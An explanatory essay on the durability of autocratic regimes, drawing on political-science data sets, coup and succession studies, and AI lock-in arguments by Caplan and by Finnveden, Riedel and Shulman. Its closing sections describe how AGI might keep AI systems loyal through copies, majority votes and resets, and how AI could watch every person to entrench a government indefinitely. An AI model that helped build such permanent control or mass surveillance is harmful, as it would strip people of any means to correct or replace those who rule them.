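# How long dictatorships last, and what the record says about permanent autocracy under advanced AI

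## How long autocratic regimes last

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a government whose leaders took or hold power by means other than reasonably fair, competitive elections. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, counted 54 autocracies in power in 2010, in about a third of the world's countries. China's governed about a fifth of the world's people. No autocracy has yet proved permanent. Some collapsed within months, a few lasted for centuries, and most of those in power today are only decades old.

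Some writers on artificial intelligence think this pattern could break. They worry about lock-in, a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, such as who governs. They argue that a government might never fall if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. To weigh that argument, one first needs to know how long autocracies have lasted without AGI, and the answer depends heavily on which duration one measures.

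### Leaders, regimes and spells

Leader tenure, the period one ruler stays in office, is the simplest duration to measure. An autocratic regime lasts longer and is a period of undemocratic government under one set of basic rules about which group supplies the leaders and shapes policy. An autocratic spell is longer still and is an unbroken run of years without democracy, whoever is in charge.

Iran shows how much the three can differ. Geddes and colleagues treat the country's whole history since 1925 as one spell containing two regimes. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy that year, and his son succeeded him; the shah made policy with a small group of advisers he had picked himself. The 1979 revolution ended that regime after 54 years. The clerics who took over arrested most of the shah's senior officials who were still in the country and filled the top posts with a new elite. Ruhollah Khomeini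 led the new regime until 1989, and Ali Khamenei followed him under the same basic rules.

American and Israeli airstrikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). It is unclear how much Mojtaba governs. According to *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has led decision-making since the killing. In August 2026 Mojtaba was still out of public view, and Israeli officials believed he was badly wounded. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, also cited former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who thought the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, might now dominate key decisions. By the definitions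 above, Mojtaba is the third leader of Iran's second regime. If the Guards displaced the clerics as the group that picks leaders and sets policy, that would begin a third regime, even if a Khamenei remained leader in name.

### How Geddes, Wright and Frantz date a regime

The data set behind these definitions covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in independent countries with more than a million inhabitants. It contains 4,587 country-years (one country in one year). It classifies foreign occupation, provisional governments and periods without a central government separately from autocracy.

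An autocratic regime can start in three ways. First, an executive may take power undemocratically, meaning by any route other than winning a reasonably fair competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population could vote, or constitutionally succeeding someone who had won one. Second, an elected government may change the rules to limit later competition, for instance by arresting opposition politicians. Third, the military may allow elections but either ban a party that many people would have voted for or dictate policy in important areas.

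The rules for endings are similar to these. A regime ends when someone from outside the incumbent's camp wins a competitive election and takes office. It also ends when a coup, uprising, civil war or invasion replaces the government with one that follows different rules, or when the ruling group changes the rules so much that leaders come from a different group or a different group chooses major policies.

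Most cases are easy to date, but coups by one officer against another are harder. For these, Geddes and colleagues look at the inner circle, the few people whose support a ruler needs. They record a change of leader if the new ruler comes from the same circle, and a new regime if the circle changes too, for example when officers from one ethnic group oust those from another in a country where politics is divided by ethnicity. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from his inner circle, so the regime continued.

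They also sort regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A ruling party has this control in a dominant-party regime, and a royal family has it in a monarchy. In a military regime, it belongs to a group of officers who can restrain the one at the top. In a personalist regime, one person, who may or may not be an officer, has control unchecked by a party or the officer corps. Two rarer types are oligarchies, which hold competitive elections that exclude most of the population, as South Africa did before 1994, and indirect military rule, in which elected politicians govern within limits set by the army. For most comparisons, these two types and any hybrids go into the nearest of the four main groups.

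Classifying regimes this way takes judgment, so José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland built a rival data set on rules that anyone can apply in the same way. They count an autocracy as military if its leader has ever been an officer. By that rule, Idi Amin's Uganda was a military dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues call it personalist because Amin shut most of the army out of decisions. The simpler rule yields more than twice as many country-years of military rule as their classification does. It also gives odd results when researchers use it to date regimes. Bolivia from 1964 to 1979 looks like one regime because officers or former officers led it throughout, even though power passed from a populist alliance of soldiers and civilians to a junta and then to a single strongman. Mexico's ruling-party regime appears to end in the 1940s, when a general handed the presidency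 to a lawyer from the same party.

Simple rules let other researchers check and repeat the coding. Geddes and colleagues accept this and try to make their own coding easier to check and repeat. They decide beforehand which facts matter, and their coders answer factual questions, such as how many people died when the regime fell or whether the dictator has had other officers jailed. In *Military Rule*, a review of the field, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) found three meanings of that term in common use and warned that the choice of data set can determine the results.

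A coder who relies on judgment must also decide how large a change in the rules makes a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use nearly the same definition but set a lower threshold. They divide the Pahlavi monarchy at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the 1953 coup that removed Mohammad Mosaddeq, an elected prime minister, and they count the ten weeks between the shah's flight and the founding of the Islamic Republic separately. Geddes and colleagues considered the Mosaddeq years but counted the monarchy as one regime, because they judged that the shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system at will. Across the country-years that both projects cover, Geddes and colleagues find 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods, 487 in all, while Djuve and colleagues find 925 regimes.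 The measured length of a regime therefore depends on the threshold, and lowering it can cut the average almost in half.

### What the counts show

In Geddes, Wright and Frantz's data, the median autocratic regime lasts 14 years. The failure rate, which is the chance that a regime still in power falls in a given year, differs greatly by type. It is about 2% for monarchies and about 13% for military regimes. Military regimes are the most fragile type, which is a little surprising because they control the weapons.

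The other two types lie between these extremes. Military and personalist regimes together have a median life of eight years, which corresponds to a steady failure rate of about 8% a year. Military regimes fail faster than that, so personalist ones must fail more slowly. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies together typically last a little over two decades, which implies a failure rate of about 3% a year.

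Autocratic leaders last about seven years on average, half as long as regimes. About 5% of leaders lose office each year in monarchies, and between 16% and 20% do in military regimes, depending on whether one uses Milan Svolik's data on leaders or the similar Archigos dataset. These figures leave out natural deaths and foreign invasions. Leaders and regimes fall at nearly the same rate only in personalist regimes, as one would expect where the ruler more or less is the regime. About 45% of leadership changes since the Second World War also brought down the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

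Researchers have nevertheless often used the survival of leaders, or the time until democracy, to measure how long regimes last. Counting every fallen leader as a fallen regime makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are. Counting only transitions to democracy makes them look more durable than they are. The Polity project scores countries from −10 to 10, and researchers commonly treat an autocracy as over when its score reaches 7. By that measure, the median autocracy lasts 28 years, twice the figure for regimes. The democracy-or-dictatorship coding of Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland gives a median of 23 years. Another Polity measure registers any shift of three points, and it would count Iran's 1979 revolution as democratization because the country's score rose.

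Such slips can lead to conclusions the data don't support. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships, but their data counted a dictatorship as ending only when democracy followed. Geddes and colleagues point out that this shows only that crises do not make democratization more likely, and leaves open whether crises bring dictators down.

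The distinction matters just as much for the question of permanence. A spell of autocracy can last even if no single regime does, as long as each dictatorship is replaced by another, which has been the more common outcome. Regime failure rates are therefore the relevant evidence on whether one particular group could rule forever. For whether democracy will ever return, the relevant evidence is the length of autocratic spells, which last about twice as long as regimes.

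### The arithmetic of a constant failure rate

If a regime has the same chance *h* of failing each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to the two published rates and to a rough rate for all autocratic regimes. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010. The other 226 had ended, which over 4,587 country-years gives a rate of about 5% a year.

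| Failure rate per year | Half have fallen after | Survive 50 years | Survive 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 36% | 13% |
| 5% (all types, roughly) | 14 years | 8% | 0.6% |
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |

The middle row reproduces the 14-year median that Geddes and colleagues report, which suggests that a constant rate is a tolerable first approximation for the whole group. The top row is less certain than it looks because it depends on only 19 monarchies, of which 12 collapsed. With so few collapses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 3.5% a year, which would leave between 37% and 3% of monarchies surviving a century.

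Small differences in the annual failure rate matter greatly over long periods. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a failure rate of about 0.07% a year, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. At any constant rate above zero, a regime will eventually fail. It has a real chance of lasting forever only if its failure rate keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a finite sum. For example, a regime that started at 2% a year and halved its rate every ten years would have about a two-in-three chance of never falling.

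Autocratic regimes are, on average, less likely to fail as they age. They are typically more fragile in their early years, and Djuve and colleagues build this into their statistical models. But the average failure rate can fall even if no regime becomes safer, because the more fragile regimes tend to fail sooner. Suppose half the regimes in a group fail at 2% a year and half at 13%. The average rate starts at 7.5%. Twenty years later, most of the fragile regimes have gone and the average among the survivors is 2.9%, although each survivor is as vulnerable as it was at the start. A table of durations therefore cannot show whether old regimes grew stronger or were strong from the start.

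### Regimes that have not ended yet

Another difficulty is that the final length of the 54 regimes still in power in 2010 is unknown, a problem statisticians call censoring. *Autocratic Regime Data* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) codes them all as "still in power on December 31, 2010". Dropping them would bias any average downwards, because long-lived regimes are the most likely to still be in power. Treating their age in 2010 as their final length would also bias it downwards, but by less.

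Suppose that three of five regimes fell after 5, 10 and 15 years, and the other two are still in power after 40 and 60. The three that fell lasted 10 years on average, and the average for all five so far is 26. A better method is to divide the number of endings by the total years in power. Three endings in 130 years is a failure rate of 2.3% a year, which implies an expected life of about 43 years. Failure rates are a safer guide than average durations because they count the years the surviving regimes have lasted without treating those regimes as finished.

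The start of the data creates a bias in the other direction. A regime already in power in 1946, like the Pahlavi monarchy, enters the data after surviving for years, while one that rose in 1925 and fell in 1935 never enters. Long-lived regimes are therefore over-represented among those that began before the war. Counting only the years at risk after 1946 also removes most of this bias.

A few autocratic regimes have lasted for centuries without advanced technology, and most of them were hereditary monarchies or something close to it. Oman's ruling dynasty dates from the middle of the eighteenth century. Djuve and colleagues date the start of Japan's Tokugawa regime to 1615, about 250 years before it fell in 1868. Long-lived regimes also include the Soviet Communist Party's, which lasted from 1917 to 1991, and that of Mexico's ruling party, which governed for seven decades until it lost the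 presidential election of 2000. North Korea's current regime dates from 1948 and China's from 1949, so each has passed or is about to pass the age at which the Soviet regime fell.

### The record since 2010

Djuve and colleagues extend the record back to 1789 and forward to 2016, covering more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Using a statistical model, they found four dates at which the worldwide frequency of breakdowns shifted: 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and comparatively rare from 1881 to 1913 and after 1995. In 1848, about a fifth of all regimes fell, compared with 1% to 5% a year between 1880 and the First World War. About three-quarters of the years that Geddes and colleagues cover lie within the second period of frequent breakdowns, so their failure rates may overstate how fragile autocracies have been since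 the mid-1990s.

At least five of the 54 regimes still in power in 2010 have since fallen. Four of them, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, fell in the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of that year. By 2014, when Geddes and colleagues reviewed the outcomes, two-thirds of the region's autocracies had survived the uprisings. Of the four countries whose regimes fell, only Tunisia had become a democracy, and its president suspended parliament in 2021.

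They listed Syria as undecided, and it remained so for another decade. Bashar al-Assad lost much of the country, won most of it back with Russian and Iranian help, and by 2023 had regained Syria's seat in the Arab League. In December 2024 rebels took Damascus within two weeks of launching an offensive, and Assad fled to Moscow, 54 years after his father seized power. A researcher who ended a study a year earlier would have recorded the regime as having outlasted its uprising.

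## How dictators lose power and what keeps them in it

Assad lost power to a rebel army, which is unusual. Dictators more often fall to people inside their own government. The political scientist Milan Svolik documented this by recording how authoritarian leaders left office between 1946 and 2008. As McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, summarizes his results, roughly two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Svolik's book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), breaks down 303 such exits:

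| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The 68% is the coup share of the exits in the table, which leaves out leaders who died in office or left under the regime's own rules. It is therefore not the chance that a given dictator will fall to a coup. The public version of the data, *svolik_leader*, covers 708 periods in office, of which 641 had ended by the close of 2008. Coups account for 202 of those endings, a little under a third. They make up only about half of the 390 endings classed as irregular, probably because that group includes the 86 leaders who left through illness or death. Without those leaders the group shrinks to 304, almost exactly the total in the book.

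Svolik (2012) distinguishes two threats to a dictator. The population poses the problem of authoritarian control, and the inner circle poses the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. The table suggests that the inner circle is the more pressing threat for most rulers.

### How a ruler outgrows his inner circle

A new dictator has to promise his inner circle a share of both the spoils and the power. The power matters more because an ally who loses his ministry or regiment also loses the means of punishing the next broken promise, while one who doesn't get his money is only poorer for a while. No court can enforce the bargain, so the inner circle's only real sanction is to rebel, and a rebellion may fail.

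Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, built a game-theoretic model of this relationship and developed it further in the book. In each round, the ruler chooses whether to take some power from his allies, who see only imperfect signs of what he did. If he dismisses a general, for instance, they may not know whether the general was plotting or the ruler is replacing independent commanders with men who depend on him. The allies then decide whether to rebel. If they don't, the ruler keeps whatever he took, and any later rebellion is less likely to succeed.

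In simplified form, an ally does better by rebelling when the chance of success, multiplied by what he would have under a successor who shared power, exceeds what he expects from staying loyal. Suppose a place in the inner circle is worth 10 if the ruler shares power and 6 if the ruler has made a power grab. A rebellion has a 70% chance of restoring the 10 and otherwise leaves the ally with nothing, so rebelling is worth 7. An ally who was sure of the grab would rebel, because loyalty would be worth only 6. If he thought a dismissal was equally likely to be innocent or part of a grab, loyalty would be worth 8 and he would wait.

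Now suppose the grab was real and has cut a rebellion's chance of success to 45%. Rebelling is now worth only 4.5, while loyalty still brings the allies 6, so they stay loyal even if they know by now exactly what happened. The ruler can take more, and each further grab makes him safer.

Svolik calls a ruler an established autocrat once his inner circle can no longer credibly threaten to remove him. Before that point the dictatorship is contested. A contested ruler keeps his promises because he has to, and he can still fall if his allies wrongly conclude that he has cheated them. Joseph Stalin is the standard example of a ruler who went from contested to established. He purged Leon Trotsky's left wing of the Soviet Communist Party, then Nikolai Bukharin's right wing, then many of the old revolutionaries, and he ruled until he died in 1953. McGovern adds that purges destroy the trust and contacts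 that allies need to organize a coup. In her account, a purge puts the ruler in more danger in the short run, because it angers armed and powerful people, but leaves him safer if he survives it.

### Does the danger fall with time?

If the model is right, a ruler's risk of a coup should fall the longer he stays in office. Svolik's data fit that prediction. The median leader lasted three and a half years, and about 10% lasted 20 years or longer. With that median, only about 2% would have lasted 20 years if every leader had faced the same constant risk. Part of the difference comes from the many leaders who lasted less than a year. Without them, the median is six years.

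These figures cover exits of every kind. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, that the risk of a coup declines on average during the first few years in all kinds of dictatorship. They attribute this partly to dictators removing their least reliable supporters from the command of troops, and partly to the least stable dictatorships dropping out of the data, which also affects regime failure rates. The decline alone therefore cannot confirm Svolik's model.

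The decline doesn't always continue, either. In regimes that never create a ruling party, Geddes and colleagues found a large spike in coup attempts after about ten years. Officers who carry out a successful coup rise quickly through the ranks. A decade later, many of them have retired or lost their posts, and younger men, who owe the dictator less, command the troops. A ruler who has gained the upper hand over one generation of officers may therefore have to do so again with the next.

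In *A very grim portrait* (2023), Meduza spoke to a researcher who had been studying personalist leaders with at least 20 years in office. These leaders were vulnerable to coups early in their rule, but after 20 years death was the main way they left power.

### Soldiers and councils

The two problems are connected, because the soldiers a ruler needs to control the population could also remove him. He must give them weapons, money and organization to put down an uprising, and they can use all three to bargain with him. Svolik argues that the danger of military intervention is greatest when the threat from the population is moderate. Under a slight threat, the ruler hardly needs the army. Under a severe one, he gives the officers most of what they want, so they have little reason to move against him. Under a moderate threat, each side tests how far it can push the other.

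Parties, ruling councils and regular meetings of the elite can make power-sharing less dangerous. If the ruler must put appointments and budgets before a politburo each month, its members can tell an innocent dismissal from a power grab. This makes cheating riskier for the ruler. It also makes it safer for him to keep his word, because the members are less likely to rebel by mistake. In the example above, the ally who waited was unsure what the ruler was doing, and he would have found out in time from a council.

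However, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that these bodies help a dictatorship survive only while the inner circle can credibly threaten to rebel. Once power shifts far enough towards the ruler, he can stop consulting them or abolish them. The existence of a politburo is therefore weak evidence that anyone constrains the ruler.

### When supporters cannot keep their side of the bargain

In Svolik's model, the danger is that the ruler will break his promise to share power. Geddes and colleagues point out that his supporters may also be unable to keep their promise to support him. Benin's army in 1965 had about 1,700 men and only 43 officers of its own, and it was split by regional loyalties. Officers overthrew one government after another between 1963 and 1972, even though successive military rulers tried to share power. One ruler gave captains, lieutenants and sergeants places in the leadership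 so that every group in the army had a voice, but another faction removed him within two years.

Sharing failed in Benin because a small group of soldiers can carry out a coup. Soldiers generally don't want to fight each other, so if a few of them seize the airport and the presidential palace, the rest of the army tends to go along, as it did with the coup that brought the current ruler to power. Plots with fewer than 20 participants have occasionally succeeded. A general in the inner circle may sincerely promise loyalty, but his promise is worth little if his subordinates put their faction leader's orders above his. The ruler therefore gains little by sharing and does better to spend the money on protecting himself.

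A united army can hold its ruler to a bargain. In the 1950s Colombia's military leader, General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, tried to found a party of his own. More than a hundred angry officers met with him for several hours, and he let the party quietly disappear.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) write in *Power Concentration* that all members of the inner circle want the regime to survive but compete with one another for power. To track who is winning, they built a measure of personalism from eight indicators. These include whether the dictator personally controls the security services, appointments to high office and military promotions, whether he has created his own armed force or party, and whether the party's executive committee merely approves his decisions. A statistical model combines the indicators into one score for each year. The yearly scores can show a ruler gathering power within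 a single regime, which a fixed label such as "military" or "personalist" would miss.

### Parties that dictators create for themselves

About 60% of the groups that established dictatorships after 1946 were not organized as parties when they took power. In 38% of those cases someone later created a party to support the regime, and in another 9% the dictator took over an existing one. Geddes and colleagues argue that dictators create these parties to protect themselves from the armed men who brought them to power. A party's civilian supporters cannot outfight an army, but officers prefer coups that nobody resists, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

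Paraguay's dictator, Alfredo Stroessner, used his Colorado Party to counter opposition in the army after two senior officers publicly attacked a treaty he meant to sign. The party hired or borrowed more than 1,400 vehicles, brought 50,000 people into the capital to cheer for him, and gave them lunch, red T-shirts and his portrait. The army then dropped its objections.

If this explanation is right, dictators should control the new parties, and in three quarters of cases the dictator or a close relative did lead the party. Dictators with such parties were also more likely to control the security services personally (72%, against 27% in regimes that never had a party) and to set up a loyal paramilitary force (52% against 17%). Geddes and colleagues checked that these gaps were not simply due to differences between countries by comparing each regime with itself before and after it gained a party,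 and the pattern held. In military-led regimes, the same comparison showed that rulers consulted other officers less once they had a party.

Splits in an army are hard to observe directly, so the rank and age of the first dictator serve as a crude stand-in. In a disciplined army, a captain who leads a coup hands power to a general, so a captain who keeps it probably commands a faction. Among 135 leaders who took power by force, two thirds of the low-ranking officers created parties, compared with just over a quarter of the middle- and high-ranking ones.

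The evidence that these parties prevent coups is weaker. Coup attempts succeeded 22% of the time in regimes that had created a party and nearly 29% of the time in those that never did. Geddes and colleagues also followed 67 leaders who ruled first without a party and then with one, and found that the risk of coups was lower afterwards. Because each leader is compared only with himself, fragile rulers dropping out cannot explain the difference. In their broader models, however, the link was at best marginally significant. It also held only for coups by insiders who wanted to replace the leader and keep the regime, with no clear protection against outsiders who wanted to bring down both.

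Regimes with parties nevertheless last much longer. Geddes and colleagues estimated yearly rates of breakdown, allowing for each regime's age and for differences between countries and years. The last column is calculated with each rate held constant.

| Ruling party | Breakdown rate per year | Half have fallen after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 7 years |
| Created after the seizure of power | 4.5% | 15 years |
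| Formed earlier to contest elections | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Formed earlier to fight an insurgency | 1.9% | 36 years |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because both groups usually took power by force, most often in a coup. Still, dictators who build a party may have been stronger to begin with, so the party may not explain the whole difference. Since the parties did not reliably stop coups aimed at the regime, their benefit must come largely from something else, such as the local officials and informers who help the regime manage ordinary people.

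### Why regimes break down, and where the two books differ

According to a review of *How Dictatorships Work* in Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, coups ended about a third of autocratic regimes and elections ended about a quarter. Coups thus account for a smaller share of regime endings than of forced removals of leaders, partly because many coups replace the leader but leave the regime in place.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes more durable and party-led regimes less so. The Benin case suggests that military regimes gain because a strong ruler can end the contest among factions. A party that existed before the dictator took power already has ways of settling disputes and choosing leaders, and he may have to weaken these to free himself from the party's control.

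Svolik, like Geddes and colleagues, treats the inner circle as a ruler's most immediate danger, and both books argue that he shares power only as long as others can force him to. But Svolik chiefly doubts the ruler's promise to share power, because he can grab more of it without being noticed. Geddes and colleagues think that where many officers command troops, the supporters' promise not to oust him is often less credible than his promise to them.

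Svolik argues that regular institutions let the elite watch the ruler, and that the prospect of promotion gives party members a reason to stay loyal. Geddes and colleagues accept that parties which led a revolution or an independence movement can restrain a dictator. But they think that parties founded by a sitting dictator usually help him escape restraint, and they reject Beatriz Magaloni's suggestion that dictators willingly give a party control over high office. They argue that a dictator accepts such limits when the alternative is not becoming dictator at all. Their main exception is Mexico's ruling party, which was created after the seizure of power but did control who became president.

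Svolik's established autocrat is secure as a leader, but his regime may not survive the succession. The findings on party-led regimes show that a ruler can become this secure by weakening the organization that would have outlived him.

### When a dictator dies in office

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, their article in Good Authority, gives the main figures. The regime was still in place the following year in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of leadership change, including coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a leader died, compared with 32% when leaders left in other ways. An article on the same research, reposted by the Israeli website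 Madan, gives a survival figure of 92% for 79 deaths up to 2014. The exact percentage therefore depends on the version, but in both, the regime usually survived the leader's death.

Uzbekistan was a typical case. Islam Karimov ruled from independence in 1991 until his death in September 2016. The chairman of the Senate should have taken over under the constitution, but the elite passed power to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the political system carried on.

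Comparing these deaths with coups and revolts understates their danger to the regime, because coups and revolts are often attempts to bring it down. An ordinary year is a fairer benchmark. Autocratic regimes as a whole fail at about 5% a year. At that rate, 77% would survive five years, almost the same as the 76% that survive the five years after a leader's death. But after a death, about 13% fall by the following year, and the rate then drops to roughly 3% a year. A leader's death does seem to put a regime in danger, but only briefly, and most regimes survive it.

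When the leader died, 22% of highly personalized dictatorships, where power rests with one person, collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another institution able to manage the succession. These percentages are imprecise because they rest on about ten collapses among 79 cases, but they fit the finding by Geddes and colleagues that a crisis is especially likely when a dictator who has concentrated great power dies. When a leader's death led to a change of regime, a new autocracy followed 70% of the time.

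These 79 leaders are not a fair sample of dictators. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. To die in office, a ruler must avoid every coup, revolt and lost election, which is easier if the people around him are content with the regime. Those people then have good reason to agree quickly on a successor so that they can keep their privileges. The survival figures therefore describe regimes that were already stable enough to keep a leader until he died. We cannot infer from them what would happen if a dictator facing a restless army or angry crowds died. They also exclude killings such as Khamenei's.

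Later events show how the selection works. In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz named Zimbabwe as a country at elevated risk if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. The army forced him out the following year. Algeria's Abdelaziz Bouteflika and Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, two other ageing rulers without a chosen successor, lost power in 2019 after mass protests. A count of deaths in office leaves out all three, because the trouble that might have followed their deaths came while they were alive and ended their rule.

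## How arguments about AI lock-in use the historical record

Writers who warn about permanent autocracy tend to reason from a few famous regimes and rarely start from counts. The economist Bryan Caplan took this approach in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote about totalitarian regimes, dictatorships that try to remake how people think and live, and observed that the main ones had been short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China turned away from Mao's policies soon after he died.

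Caplan asked whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. If such regimes always collapse on their own, they hardly threaten the long-run future. But if past ones fell through bad luck or avoidable mistakes, a later one could learn from them and last indefinitely.

### Caplan's answer

Caplan concluded that totalitarianism could have lasted much longer than it did. In his account, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he went to war with countries that could defeat him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died and were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their successors introduced reforms later, in better times, because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He argues that the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hard-liners for the post that Mikhail Gorbachev won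 in 1985.

The evidence is thin, as Caplan partly admits. He counts the governments of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation because they fell together. In his claim about Germany, he also leaves out the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, although the war was going badly by then.

Caplan sees succession as the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, because a regime may change course or collapse when its leader dies or leaves. Stalin's and Mao's regimes changed course after their deaths, but neither collapsed by the definitions political scientists use. The Soviet Communist Party governed for another 38 years, and China's still governs. Caplan is therefore measuring how long totalitarian policies lasted, which is shorter than how long the regimes lasted, and he notes that ordinary authoritarian government has been quite durable. Most regimes survive a leader's death, but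 his cases show that a surviving regime can still abandon the leader's aims.

Caplan thinks the successors lost faith largely because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian state can shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become easy to conquer. If it stays open, it exposes its future leaders to a better way of life. This dilemma would disappear if no free countries were left. In an early summary for Econlib (2005), he named two great dangers: technology that helps solve the succession problem, and movement towards world government.

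He put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5%. His estimate depended far more on the number of independent countries than on cheap genetic screening for personality. It dropped to 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. With cheap screening, it was 3% if parents controlled the technology and 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

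Caplan thought better surveillance would make little difference, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He was more worried about ways to detect hidden sceptics within the party, and about drugs or treatments that kept a leader alive. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible, because he thought modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

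### What "AGI and Lock-in" claims

The most detailed case for permanence is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and the same methods could preserve a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

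The argument requires that people first learn to build aligned AGI, meaning systems that reliably pursue the goals they were given. It also requires the institution to have uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time. The institution could gain that dominance if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

Given these conditions, the institution must store its goals without loss, keep its AI systems working towards them, and stop anyone from interfering.

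Storing the founders' wishes is the easiest part. Written laws leave gaps that later readers fill in their own way, but an institution could keep intact an AI system that understood those wishes and consult it about new cases. Copying protects the system against damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

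Keeping the systems loyal is harder, because an AI's goals might shift as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting fresh copies of the original system for important decisions, briefing each differently, and taking a majority vote. Other copies could supervise the systems that do daily work and reset them often. An institution that still feared change could ban the ideas that caused trouble, or halt technological progress.

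They are confident about the first and third tasks but less certain about the second, because they cannot rule out every way in which goals might drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it never met an alien civilization.

### Four past sources of instability

No government has come close to such a lifespan. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine why past governments failed and list four sources of instability. They conclude that this instability "shouldn't be taken as strong evidence that stability will be impossible."

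Foreign intervention includes invasions, such as the defeat of Nazi Germany and the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, and subtler influences. For the latter, they cite Caplan on the Soviet elite, and Japan, which had almost entirely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign powers, so AGI removes this threat only indirectly, by making world government easier to establish or maintain. For example, rival states that didn't trust one another might build an AI system together to enforce a compromise.

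Ageing and death bring new leaders with new views. AGI might speed up medicine enough to end ageing, and AI systems needn't die in any case. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how much this turnover has mattered, and cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

New technology and social change can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such shifts would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one group dominated the world and commanded any number of loyal AI systems, because it would be very hard for a rival to overtake. One exception is a dominant government that wants both to obey its people and to leave their beliefs alone. If technology changed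 what the people wanted, the government would have to give up one of those aims or give up power.

Internal rebellion takes two forms. In the first, soldiers or other essential supporters turn on the government or stand aside while others attack it. Aligned AI systems in those posts would do neither. In the second, rebels defeat a government whose supporters stay loyal. This would require the two sides to be more evenly matched than they would be under a dominant institution.

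Such an institution could, if necessary, assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in price would cut that to $7 trillion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect cheaper hardware and a much richer world, and think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

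### How the four sources compare with recorded exits

*AGI and Lock-in* cites neither Geddes nor Svolik, and only one of its references deals with how authoritarian governments consolidate power. Its argument doesn't strictly need a count of past failures, because if AGI removed the causes of those failures, the old failure rates would no longer apply. But without counts, a reader can't tell how much each of the paper's four sources of danger contributed to past collapses. The list of sources is also not meant to be complete, so removing all four would lower the risk of collapse, but not necessarily to zero.

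The political-science data can partly fill this gap. The data record events, such as a coup or a lost election, while *AGI and Lock-in* mixes events with underlying causes, so the two match only roughly.

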